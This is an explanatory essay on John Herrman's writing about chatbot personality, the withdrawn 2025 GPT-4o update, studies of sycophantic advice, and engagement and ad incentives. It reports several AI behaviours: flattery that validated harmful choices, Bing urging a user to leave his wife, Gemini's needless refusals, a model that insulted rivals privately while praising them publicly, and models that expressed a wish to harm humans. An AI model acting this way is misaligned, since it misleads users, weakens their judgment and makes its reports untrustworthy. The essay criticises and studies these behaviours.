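# John Herrman on chatbot personality, flattery and engagement

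## John Herrman and where a chatbot's personality comes from

John Herrman is the technology columnist of New York Magazine, where he writes the column "Screen Time". Since early 2023 he has written often about chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer typed questions in conversational prose. Much of that writing concerns their personality, meaning the consistent tone, manner and apparent character that training and instructions give them. Discussions of chatbot personality often involve sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests, and engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure engagement in time spent, messages sent or return visits.

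Herrman came to chatbots from reporting on platforms and media. He worked at Gizmodo and Popular Mechanics, edited BuzzFeed's technology section, co-edited the website The Awl, and then reported for the New York Times before New York Magazine hired him in August 2022, according to Roush's *New York Magazine hires Herrman to cover tech* (2022). His subjects at the Times included the odd "pseudo-brands" that fill Amazon's listings, which he covered in *All Your Favorite Brands, From BSTOEM to ZGGCD* (2020). He tends to ask what a product is for and who gains from the usual description of it. Herrman once posted that talking about the utility of AI does tech companies "a massive favor", because they are really doing what they have always done, locking people in and keeping them engaged. But in a 2024 radio appearance, summarized on WNYC's *John Herrman* page, he argued that TikTok owed its rise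 more to its users' willingness to engage than to an almighty algorithm.

### How a chatbot gets its manner

Every chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text. During pretraining, the main phase of learning, the company has the model predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and forum threads, and adjusts it when it predicts badly. This produces a "base model", which will continue almost any document in almost any voice. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a short story that a base model completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants too, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue that story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants. Marks and his co-authors, who work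 at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas".

A base model can already serve as a crude chatbot. The developer formats the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the most likely continuation of the user's question is an answer. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the question.

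Companies then train the model further, and for manner the important technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers. The company usually trains a second model to predict those ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the reward signal, the score that tells the chatbot's model in training which answers to favor. Over many rounds the company adjusts the model toward high-scoring answers. If the raters like warmth, the answers get warmer, whether or not anyone at the company ever wrote down "be warm". (Some companies do write it down. OpenAI trains its models on principles such as "be empathetic" and "be rationally optimistic", as Pillay (2026) reports in *Why AI Systems Can’t Help Developing Personalities*, and Anthropic has an 80-page document on the character it wants Claude to have.)

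The last source is the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model before the user's first message. Users normally don't see it. The AI Incident Database reproduces part of the system prompt for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in which Microsoft named the program Sydney and told it to identify itself as "Bing Search" and not as an assistant. Rewriting a system prompt requires no training, so a company can change its chatbot's manner overnight, at least on the surface.

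### Bing: the familiar voice

Microsoft added that chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its search engine in February 2023. Testers soon posted strange transcripts in which it insisted that the year was 2022, quarreled with users and then professed love, Fortune (2023) reported. The best-known case is the columnist Kevin Roose's. In The New York Times' *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), he described how the chatbot suddenly declared its love for him, then argued that his marriage was unhappy and that he should leave his wife.

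Herrman's response, "Why Bing Is Being Creepy", appeared on February 16, 2023. Hurst (2023), in *Sassy AIs are not the problem*, quotes its central passage. Herrman asks readers to think of these chatbots as tools that synthesize existing material into answers that are new or look new. If so, he writes, of course they sound familiar: "They’re reading the same stuff we are." They also take in our responses to that stuff, and the responses to those responses. Other people were comparing Sydney with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with the AI girlfriend in *Her*. On Herrman's account, the resemblance is unsurprising because the training text presumably included a vast amount of writing about both.

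Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience, made the same argument that month, calling the chatbot "autocomplete on steroids" in The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. The argument is persuasive but incomplete. The training text contains repair manuals and condolence letters as well as jealous lovers, so the text alone can't explain why the jealous lover turned up in a search engine. Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023), fills part of the gap, because it gives users a role in shaping the personality. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to "a style we didn’t intend".

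In a comment on the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), the pseudonymous writer Gwern offered a more technical guess, that Microsoft had hurriedly taken a newer model and tuned it on sample dialogues, without the training from human feedback that ChatGPT had received. Gwern was speculating from outside the company, but if the guess is right, Bing showed the public a model unusually close to its raw pretrained state, and Herrman's explanation fits it better than it would fit a more finished product.

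### Gemini: the spokesman's voice

A year later, in February 2024, Google was embarrassed in the opposite way when users noticed that its chatbot, Gemini, seemed unable to draw a white pope and illustrated a request about Nazis with people of various races in SS uniforms. In one widely shared answer, Gemini said nobody could say for certain whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had affected society more. When asked to help with an advertising campaign for meat, it suggested eating beans. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted to staff that the company had got it wrong.

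Herrman retells all this in *ChatGPT and Google Gemini Are Both Doomed*, published in Intelligencer, New York Magazine's news site. He is most interested in a stock phrase that Gemini produced after the repairs, "I'm still learning how to answer this question." He observes that people talk like that when their role requires them to be withholding, not when they speak for themselves. His examples are a coached defendant, a press secretary and an insurance company's representative denying a claim. Gemini was software mimicking a person whose job is to speak for a corporation.

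Herrman traces the problem to the lack of a defined job for general-purpose chatbots. He calls them "unscoped", a word he borrows from the linguist Emily Bender, because nobody has settled what they are for. An airline's customer-service bot can refuse to discuss Hitler and no customer will mind. A general-purpose chatbot invites the question, and any response, including a refusal, counts as the company's position. Google had avoided this for twenty years with its search engine. When people complained about results, it could point to what was on the web, and bias in a ranking is hard to argue about in lay terms. With Gemini, Herrman writes, "Google assigned itself a literal voice". He describes Gemini's character as a leader, employee, assistant and naïf all at once, with so many conflicting roles that it didn't act like a human at all.

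Sippey (2024), in *gemini's voice*, thought the headline overblown and the analysis right, and that judgment has aged well. Herrman expected success to make such characters steadily more reluctant to weigh in on things, because a product with more users has more people to offend. Refusals were only one way to go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update for flattering its users, which is close to the reverse of a press secretary's vice. Gemini itself was still a leading consumer chatbot in 2026, and not always a guarded one. Pillay describes a long-running experiment in which several companies' models carry out weekly challenges together. Gemini 2.5 Pro's private log called two rival models "smug bastards", while its messages in the public chat congratulated them. (The public half of that, admittedly, is good press-secretary form.)

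### Residue or choice

In the Bing column, Herrman explains a chatbot's personality as a residue of its training text, which nobody at Microsoft wrote. In the Gemini column, he explains it by what Google wanted and feared. He doesn't set the two explanations against each other, and they may fit together. He writes in the Gemini column that Google knew its models had learned from patchy data full of racist stereotypes and didn't want to be accused of bigotry. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* likewise treats overcorrection for racial bias as a possible cause of the pictures. On this reading, Google's choice was a reaction to what its models had learned from their training data.

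The obvious objection to the residue view is that companies now shape manner on purpose, with a great deal of training after the model has learned from text. The best evidence on how much this changes comes from Marks and colleagues. They argue that later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the characters the model has already learned, and that the result is still a character drawn from human text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering a question about why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model in charge of a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers gave another model the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it added "making paperclips", a common goal of runaway machines in writing about AI. It is very hard to see what in Anthropic's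 training would reward that answer. They also cite research that found patterns of activity inside models that occur when a model processes text in which people are being sycophantic or sarcastic. When researchers injected those patterns, the Assistant became sycophantic or sarcastic too.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* says that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, but that human-like behavior "appears to be the default" and its staff wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. This supports Herrman's 2023 argument more than one might expect from a company that deliberately trains for character.

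The residue of public writing in the training data can't explain why chatbots differ from one another. Pillay reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 less emotive and less positive than its other recent models, and a change in the tone of online writing seems unlikely to be the reason. Rival companies also train on much the same public writing, yet their chatbots have noticeably different characters. Those differences come mostly from later training and system prompts, and therefore from what developers decided or left undecided.

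The company's decisions don't always produce what it intended. When researchers trained a model only to write insecure code, it began to express a desire to harm humans. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, compared the result to a cartoon villain. Marks and colleagues explain that a character who would slip security holes into someone's program is quite possibly malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like that character in general. The wider change didn't occur when the training examples explicitly requested insecure code, because following a request doesn't imply malice. So the developer picks the examples, but the text the model learned from earlier largely determines what kind of person they imply.

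The same mechanism could plausibly explain the voice Herrman heard in Gemini. The essay *LLMs roleplay characters* suggests that most companies demand an assistant that is cheerful, helpful, truthful and incapable of embarrassing them, and leave the model to infer who behaves like that, which turns out to be someone in customer service. Herrman had already identified nearly the same kinds of people from how Gemini sounded.

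All of this rests on a theory that its proponents hold with some caution. Marks and colleagues don't know how complete it is, and Anthropic notes that later training grew substantially during 2025, which might make future models less like characters from text. Murray Shanahan, a professor of AI at Imperial College London, accepts the basic framework but told Pillay that it may be too human-centric, since the models can also play mythical and non-human roles.

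### The argument about political bias

Both explanations appear in complaints about chatbots' politics. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and it blamed "the types of training data available on the internet", as Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* reported. Meta was using the residue argument to justify a change of its own. Experts who spoke to Axios for *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought the move had more to do with pleasing the American right than with neutrality.

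Herrman discussed what seems to be this same announcement in broadcast remarks that Grabien's *Conservatives Claim AI Chatbots Are Biased Because They Don’t Like the Answers* transcribes, though the headline is blunter than he was. He fairly described Meta's case that the models have absorbed articles, academic literature and comments from practically the whole internet, along with biases that Meta calls left-leaning. He then said the complaint is also politically useful. Chatbots asked about vaccines or the 2020 election will give the consensus, that vaccines tend to help and that Joe Biden won, and some conservatives dislike those answers and love drawing attention to them. Accusing the press of bias has been useful in this way for decades, accusing Facebook and Twitter later proved useful too, and he sees AI as the next target.

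This is a convincing account of the politics but an incomplete reply to Meta, because Herrman's examples are matters of fact where the evidence is lopsided, and Meta was talking about "debated" topics. A model could be right about the 2020 election and still lean one way on abortion or taxes. NDTV's *Elon Musk’s Chatbot Can Be Non-Woke Or Truthful, Not Both* goes further than Herrman and attributes the pattern to the truth itself, which is harder to defend on questions of values.

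Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the closest thing to an experiment on how far an owner can choose a chatbot's personality. Musk has complained publicly that it is too "woke". New England Public Media (2025) reports that after a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization and got "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and it changed to "low fertility rates", one of his own causes. In July 2025 xAI instructed the model to "be politically incorrect". That same month Grok produced messages praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati commented in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* that such a system is "not that easy to control".

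The New York Times measured the drift by putting questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's summary, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had by July 11 moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk had stated his aim and controlled both the training and the system prompt. The updates moved Grok roughly in the direction he wanted, but they also made many changes he hadn't asked for.

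## Flattery: the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, three months before Grok's "MechaHitler" messages, OpenAI also released a chatbot with a personality it hadn't intended. It updated GPT-4o, its most widely used model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. The episode is a good test of Herrman's suspicion that AI companies want to keep people engaged, because OpenAI described in some detail how the flattery arose.

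### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy differs from politeness, warmth and simple error, though people call almost any overly nice chatbot sycophantic. A rough test for sycophancy is whether the answer would change if the user seemed to want a different one. If a user writes that Nice is the capital of France, a chatbot that thanks them and says the capital is Paris is being polite. A chatbot that agrees because the user seemed sure is being sycophantic. If another user simply asks for the capital and the chatbot names Nice, it has made an error, but not a sycophantic one, because nothing in the question suggested which answer would please the user. A chatbot can also be warm without being sycophantic, for example by telling someone that the fight with their sister sounds exhausting and that they should still apologize.

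Advice is harder to judge than an answer about geography. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user even though it contradicts what they wrote. They call this social sycophancy, which nobody can catch by checking facts.

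Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a definition of sycophancy that includes its cause. Under this definition, a sycophantic model tailors its responses "to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving the responses. That fairly describes what OpenAI later said had happened.

### From release to rollback

The update started reaching users on Thursday, April 24, and had reached all of them by the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it.

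Users noticed over the weekend. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a case in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. Other examples were more serious. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of a user for coming off their medication. In another screenshot, it appeared to reassure someone who said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. Any single screenshot is weak evidence, since a determined user can get a chatbot to say almost anything, but OpenAI soon confirmed the pattern. It said the model had also been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

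On Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the "last few" updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Al-Sibai, *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT's Personality Insufferable*). He also wrote that "it glazes too much", using a slang term for excessive praise (Axios, *AI sycophancy*, 2025). By the time Nolan (2025) reported on the complaints two days later, OpenAI was promising to fix the problem "asap".

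Altman's "last few" means that the trouble began before April 24. The business school professor Ethan Mollick also writes, in One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, that GPT-4o had been growing steadily more sycophantic, and that the contrast with o3, then OpenAI's flagship model, was stark even before the update.

Late on Sunday night OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the worst behavior. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

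### How the training went wrong

OpenAI published two explanations. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison found it rather thin, though he thought it notable that the company had covered a personality bug on its news page at all. The fuller explanation followed on May 2.

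OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec. The Model Spec is the company's published document on how its models should behave, and it discourages sycophancy. OpenAI decides how much weight to give each signal, and those weights shape the model's behavior.

In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' ratings can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't say what that signal measures.

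An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Say that a user shows ChatGPT a mediocre short story. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval carries a weight of w and quality carries the rest, the totals are:

- honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

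The totals are equal when w is one third. With the same answers and the same users, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 at a weight of 0.2 and loses by 0.68 to 0.72 at a weight of 0.4.

Suppose that approval starts with a weight of 0.25, and that engineers separately test two changes, each of which adds 0.05. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.705 to 0.695. OpenAI thinks something like this went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but the combination may have made the model favor flattery. Real training uses many more signals, and it changes the odds of each answer instead of selecting a single winner. But it repeats the comparison an enormous number of times, so even a slight advantage for flattery can add up.

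OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. It also said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why the tests let it through

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behavior, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. The update did well on the automated tests, but none of the ones OpenAI required for launch measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

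The A/B test results were also good, which was almost inevitable because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then asked users for much the same verdict. The test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such a test can show that users dislike a version, but it is nearly useless for showing that they like one for bad reasons.

Only the hands-on trials, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", gave any warning. Some testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but by OpenAI's account they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted its good test results over this vague unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison rightly took the phrase "vibe checks" as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on vibes,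 though in this case the testers noticed a problem that the measurements had missed.

The New York Times, which interviewed current and former employees, reported in November 2025 that the warning had been clearer than this. It said staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users, while people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to it daily. It also reported that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that a newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. If the reports are right, OpenAI knew both that flattery brought people back and that removing it made ChatGPT less appealing to them.

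OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over personality problems even when the A/B results were good. That is the right commitment, but it will be hard to keep if the Times is right that people use safer versions less.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng and her co-authors, most of them at Stanford, published the most thorough study of sycophantic advice in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several with downloadable weights, endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. They used three sets of text: 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts. One of these described a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

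For the ordinary requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it far more often. The researchers chose only Reddit posts where the forum had sided against the poster, so the human endorsement rate for those posts was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases on average, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The headline result, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", needs some care. It appears to be the average of the three sets' figures (48, 51 and 47), which would make it a gap in percentage points. The Reddit figure of 51 can't be a ratio, because the human rate in that set was zero.

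The researchers then tested the effects on people in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person whom the Reddit forum had judged wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a sycophantic model, whose endorsement rate the researchers had matched to those of leading commercial systems.

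The flattered participants were more certain that they had been right. Their ratings were 62% and 43% higher in the two imagined disputes and 25% higher in the live chat, where the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologize or repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chat. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which concerned real conflicts, as one would expect, because people know a lot about their own quarrels that a chatbot can't talk them out of in eight turns. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who got the critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who were flattered.

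Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. In their comments, they often called the flattering models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

One of the experiments varied warmth separately from flattery. Some participants read replies in a friendly, human-sounding style, and others read neutral, machine-like ones. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them either, though they trusted it less than one that supposedly came from a person. So a company could make its chatbot sound much less friendly without reducing the harm. OpenAI's testers were worried about tone in April 2025, but changing only the tone would not have fixed the problem. Goldman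 (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, cites the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo for a similar distinction between friendliness and sycophancy.

The study has limits, and most of them concern time. Parshall, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, covers outside reactions to the study, which tested only brief interactions. Nobody checked whether participants went on to apologize. The finding that sycophancy "drives engagement" rests on people saying, after one exchange, that they would use the model again. That is weaker than evidence that they did. Also, the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the measured gap may come from the critical replies making people more contrite. (The researchers did try neutral replies, and found that people often read them as approval.)

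### How sycophantic newer models are

GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models in that study were old by the time it appeared, so its figures don't describe the chatbots people use in late 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic published a more recent measurement of its own product, which Willison quotes. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

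That 9% isn't comparable with the 51% for the Reddit posts, so it doesn't show that the problem has mostly gone away. Cheng and colleagues chose cases where the user was in the wrong, whereas Anthropic looked at all kinds of requests for guidance, in many of which there was presumably nothing to flatter. Anthropic was also grading its own model. The differences between subjects are more informative than the average. Sycophancy was most common on subjects where no outside fact can settle the matter, such as relationships, and the *Science* study found that flattery changes people's minds on that kind of subject.

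### A mistake, or what selection produces

OpenAI treats the April update as a mistake in training and testing that it has learned to avoid. Several facts support this view. The company's rules discouraged sycophancy, its older reward signals had restrained it, and restoring the previous version took about a day. Users also hated the new personality once they recognized it, and there would have been no scandal if people simply wanted as much flattery as possible.

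The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues instead that flattery is the expected result of selecting for what users like, and that it merely became too obvious to ignore in April. He calls sycophancy a "dark pattern", a design that influences users against their own interests. He points out that ChatGPT's own users reward it, and so do voters on the "arena" leaderboards where AI companies compete. These voters see two models' answers side by side and choose the one they prefer, so a model that flatters can climb the rankings.

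Goedecke also relies on a post by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, about early work on chatbot memory. The original idea was to let users see the profiles the system kept of them. Parakhin says people were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and that this led to the extreme sycophancy in the training that followed. Parakhin didn't work at OpenAI, so his account is poor evidence about what happened there.

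Better evidence comes from how widespread the behavior is. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recalls that Anthropic had studied the link between sycophancy and training on human feedback in 2022 and 2023, so OpenAI can't have been surprised that it existed. In the week of the rollback, Platformer's *The AIs are trying too hard to be your friend* described an emerging tendency for chatbots, including Meta's new app as well as ChatGPT, to tell users what they want to hear. In the *Science* study, every developer's models readily endorsed users' bad behavior, which a single faulty update at OpenAI can't explain. In Goldman's report, Koyejo judged that there is no quick fix without changes to how companies train the models.

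A mistake explains why ChatGPT became so much more flattering in April 2025, and OpenAI could undo that change. Only the other reading explains why ChatGPT was already becoming more flattering before the update, and why other companies' chatbots were too. The rollback returned ChatGPT to a model that Mollick had already found sycophantic.

This supports a version of Herrman's suspicion in which nobody at OpenAI had to want a flatterer. The company trained the model on users' feedback, tested it with users, and released the version they preferred. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to correct this. They are probably right, although public ridicule did force a correction within four days. Ridicule works on flattery that people notice, such as praise for a terrible business plan. The participants who called a sycophantic model "objective" saw nothing to complain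 about and would have given it a thumbs-up.

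## Engagement: how far the comparison with social media holds

If users reward flattery that they don't notice, a lot depends on what companies do with those rewards. Herrman gave his shortest answer in a May 2025 post, where he called talk of utility a favor to tech companies and wrote that they are "doing what they've always done: trying to lock people in and keep them engaging".

Social media is the obvious precedent, and Herrman had a good example that spring. Facebook began as a way to keep up with friends. The media scholar Dave Karpf cites Herrman for figures from the company's testimony in an antitrust trial, which showed that friends' posts had fallen to 17% of the time people spent viewing content on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Anyone who still called Facebook a tool for staying in touch was describing a small part of what people did there. In his post, Herrman suggests that people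 who describe chatbots only as useful tools are making a similar mistake.

One sentence on social media isn't a full argument, but it is possible to build one around it:

1. AI companies value use and return visits.
2. A chatbot's manner affects both.
3. Companies test different versions and keep what raises use and return visits.
4. What raises use can diverge from what serves the user.

Herrman states the first premise. He implies the fourth by contrasting utility with engagement, which he would have little reason to do if the two always went together. The second and third come mostly from other critics and from OpenAI's account of how it trains and tests ChatGPT. The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025), an opinion column from the same month, shared Herrman's suspicion and argued that mainstream chatbots contribute to the problem even though their makers don't sell them as companions.

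### What OpenAI wants from its users

OpenAI denies the charge. In the summer of 2025 it said that it was trying to make ChatGPT useful and not to maximize engagement or chase clicks, as The Decoder reported. For OpenAI, the real test was whether people returned and felt they were making progress, and people would willingly pay for a tool that helped them. It also planned to remind users to take a break during long sessions. (Instagram and TikTok have break reminders too.)

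This denial is narrower than it first appears. Return visits measure engagement, and OpenAI openly used them to judge its success. Users can also feel they are making progress when they aren't. Participants in the *Science* study who got flattering replies thought those replies were better.

By the end of the year, OpenAI was more open about pursuing engagement. Herrman's December 14 column for Intelligencer, *ChatGPT Got Your Attention. Now It’ll Do Anything to Keep It* (2025), describes an internal "code red" at the company. Google was gaining momentum and Anthropic was winning business customers, so Altman told staff to pause side projects and get people using ChatGPT more. Herrman attributes the order to OpenAI losing its lead. Rival models had basically caught up, rival products had similar features, and OpenAI had enormous financial commitments to meet. He argues that a company in that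 position puts more effort into what already works.

According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the column, Altman wanted this done through "better use of user signals". Those signals include the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic eight months earlier.

### Praise, then a question

Critics have paid most attention to the way chatbots end their answers. Kevin Systrom, who co-founded Instagram, complained in May 2025 that every time he asked a question, the chatbot tried to get "yet another question out of me". He compared this to the tactics social media companies had used to grow, according to Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*. He gave no figures. In September Lila Shroff of The Atlantic reported on the same habit, calling it "chatbait" and describing chatbots that finished an answer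 by offering the user something more.

In *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking*, the artist Ben Grosser describes a fuller pattern, in which ChatGPT affirms what the user has said and then nudges them to continue. His paper draws on staged three-way conversations in which ChatGPT accommodated users' views and struggled to sustain a disagreement. These conversations are good evidence that the pattern exists, but they can't show that it keeps people talking or that OpenAI designed it to do so.

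Some closing questions are useful. If someone asks for a dinner recipe, asking whether any guests have allergies could improve the meal, while offering to make a playlist for the evening mostly prolongs the chat. One irritated commenter on the Slashdot page estimated that only one in twenty of ChatGPT's closing questions helped with the task. Another, who used Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, had not noticed the practice at all.

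There is better evidence that flattery affects how much people use a chatbot than that follow-up questions do. People in the *Science* study said they were more inclined to return to a flattering model, and The New York Times reported that users in OpenAI's test of the April update came back more often. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that some companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional manipulation, and that users then stay longer.

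OpenAI released the April update because it had tested well, then withdrew it despite those results. The premise about testing versions and keeping what raises use is therefore true of OpenAI's usual practice, but a company will sometimes give up engagement to protect its reputation.

### Subscriptions, costs and ads

The comparison with social media looks weakest on money. Facebook earns more when people scroll more, and showing them another post costs it almost nothing. A ChatGPT subscriber pays a flat fee, but every answer uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. In January 2025 Altman posted that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than expected.

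A little algebra shows what this does to the incentives. Say that a user pays a monthly fee F and sends n messages, that each answer costs the company c, and that ads bring in a per message. The company's monthly profit on that user is

F + (a − c)n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscription is $20 a month, each answer costs OpenAI one cent, and subscribers see no ads. After the cost of answers, OpenAI keeps $17 from a subscriber who sends 300 messages a month, but only $5 from one who sends 1,500. On this basis, OpenAI should prefer subscribers who pay but never use the chatbot.

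Subscribers who stop using a chatbot eventually cancel. A subscriber who sends 300 messages a month and stays for a year is worth $204. One who sends 50 messages a month and quits after three months is worth $58.50, despite being cheaper to serve. A flat fee therefore rewards a company for making its chatbot a habit while keeping each visit short, which fits OpenAI's interest in return visits and its break reminders. A company charging a flat fee has a reason to make people fond of its chatbot, but not to pad conversations with extra questions.

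Without ads, a chatbot company loses money on every message from a free user. If ads bring in 1.5 cents per message and answering costs 1 cent, a user who sends 300 messages a month earns the company $1.50, and one who sends 1,500 earns it $7.50. Once ad income per message exceeds the cost of answering, the company profits from volume much as Facebook does.

OpenAI now sells such ads. Altman had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), but on January 16, 2026, the company announced that it would test ads. They appeared in February as sponsored links at the bottom of the chat, both on the free tier and on Go, a paid tier. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and ads they have interacted with, according to the company's statement in Battelle's *First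 Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026). Within six weeks, annualized ad revenue had passed $100 million.

The ad business has grown more elaborate since then. In April OpenAI began charging advertisers by the click. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* that, among Americans using ChatGPT on desktop computers, ads were also becoming more common in conversations about shopping. By October, according to Osmundson (2026) in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, OpenAI was using a custom language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, and was auctioning the ad space. The ads still appear on the free and low-cost tiers, where Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examined who sees them.

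OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, the management scholar William Brady and the psychologist Eli Finkel argue that the business model can distort the product even if advertisers never influence an answer, because the company will make many small design decisions with time on the platform in mind. John Battelle, a longtime writer on search and advertising, expects the pressure to come from advertisers comparing results. In *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026), he notes that paying by the click lets marketers compare ChatGPT directly with Google, Meta and Amazon. If ChatGPT does worse, OpenAI will have to change the product until it does better.

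Both arguments are plausible, though Brady and Finkel's assumes that advertisers always pay for users' time. An advertiser who pays by the click pays when someone leaves, and Google made its fortune from people who typed a few words, clicked and left. Charging by the click mainly rewards OpenAI for attracting people with something to buy and getting them to trust what they see. A longer conversation helps if it reveals more about what they want, but an hour of chat about someone's childhood may not sell anything. A warm and agreeable manner could still bring in revenue, because people are probably more willing to click on a link below a reply from a chatbot they trust.

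### What people do with ChatGPT

Herrman's reading of how people use ChatGPT also makes it look more like a search engine than a social media feed. In September 2025, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard published a study of about 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts, using software to sort the messages by topic. Nearly 80% of the messages concerned practical guidance, information or writing. By June 2025, 73% were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

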